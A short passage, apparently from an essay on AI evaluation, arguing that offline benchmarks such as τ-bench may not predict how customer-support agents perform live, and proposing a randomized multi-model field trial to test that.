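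Companies seem to accept that offline tests aren't enough. According to OpenAI, its customer Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, tests each new model offline and then compares resolution rates and satisfaction in live trials. Companies would have a strong financial reason to skip the live trials if a benchmark score could reliably replace them.

A trial similar to T-Tech's could test whether τ-bench predicts live results. T-Tech's trial had random assignment and several agents serving the same customers at the same time. A company with an agent that can change records could run such a trial with perhaps ten models, including some that score badly on τ-bench, and publish their benchmark scores beside the live results.
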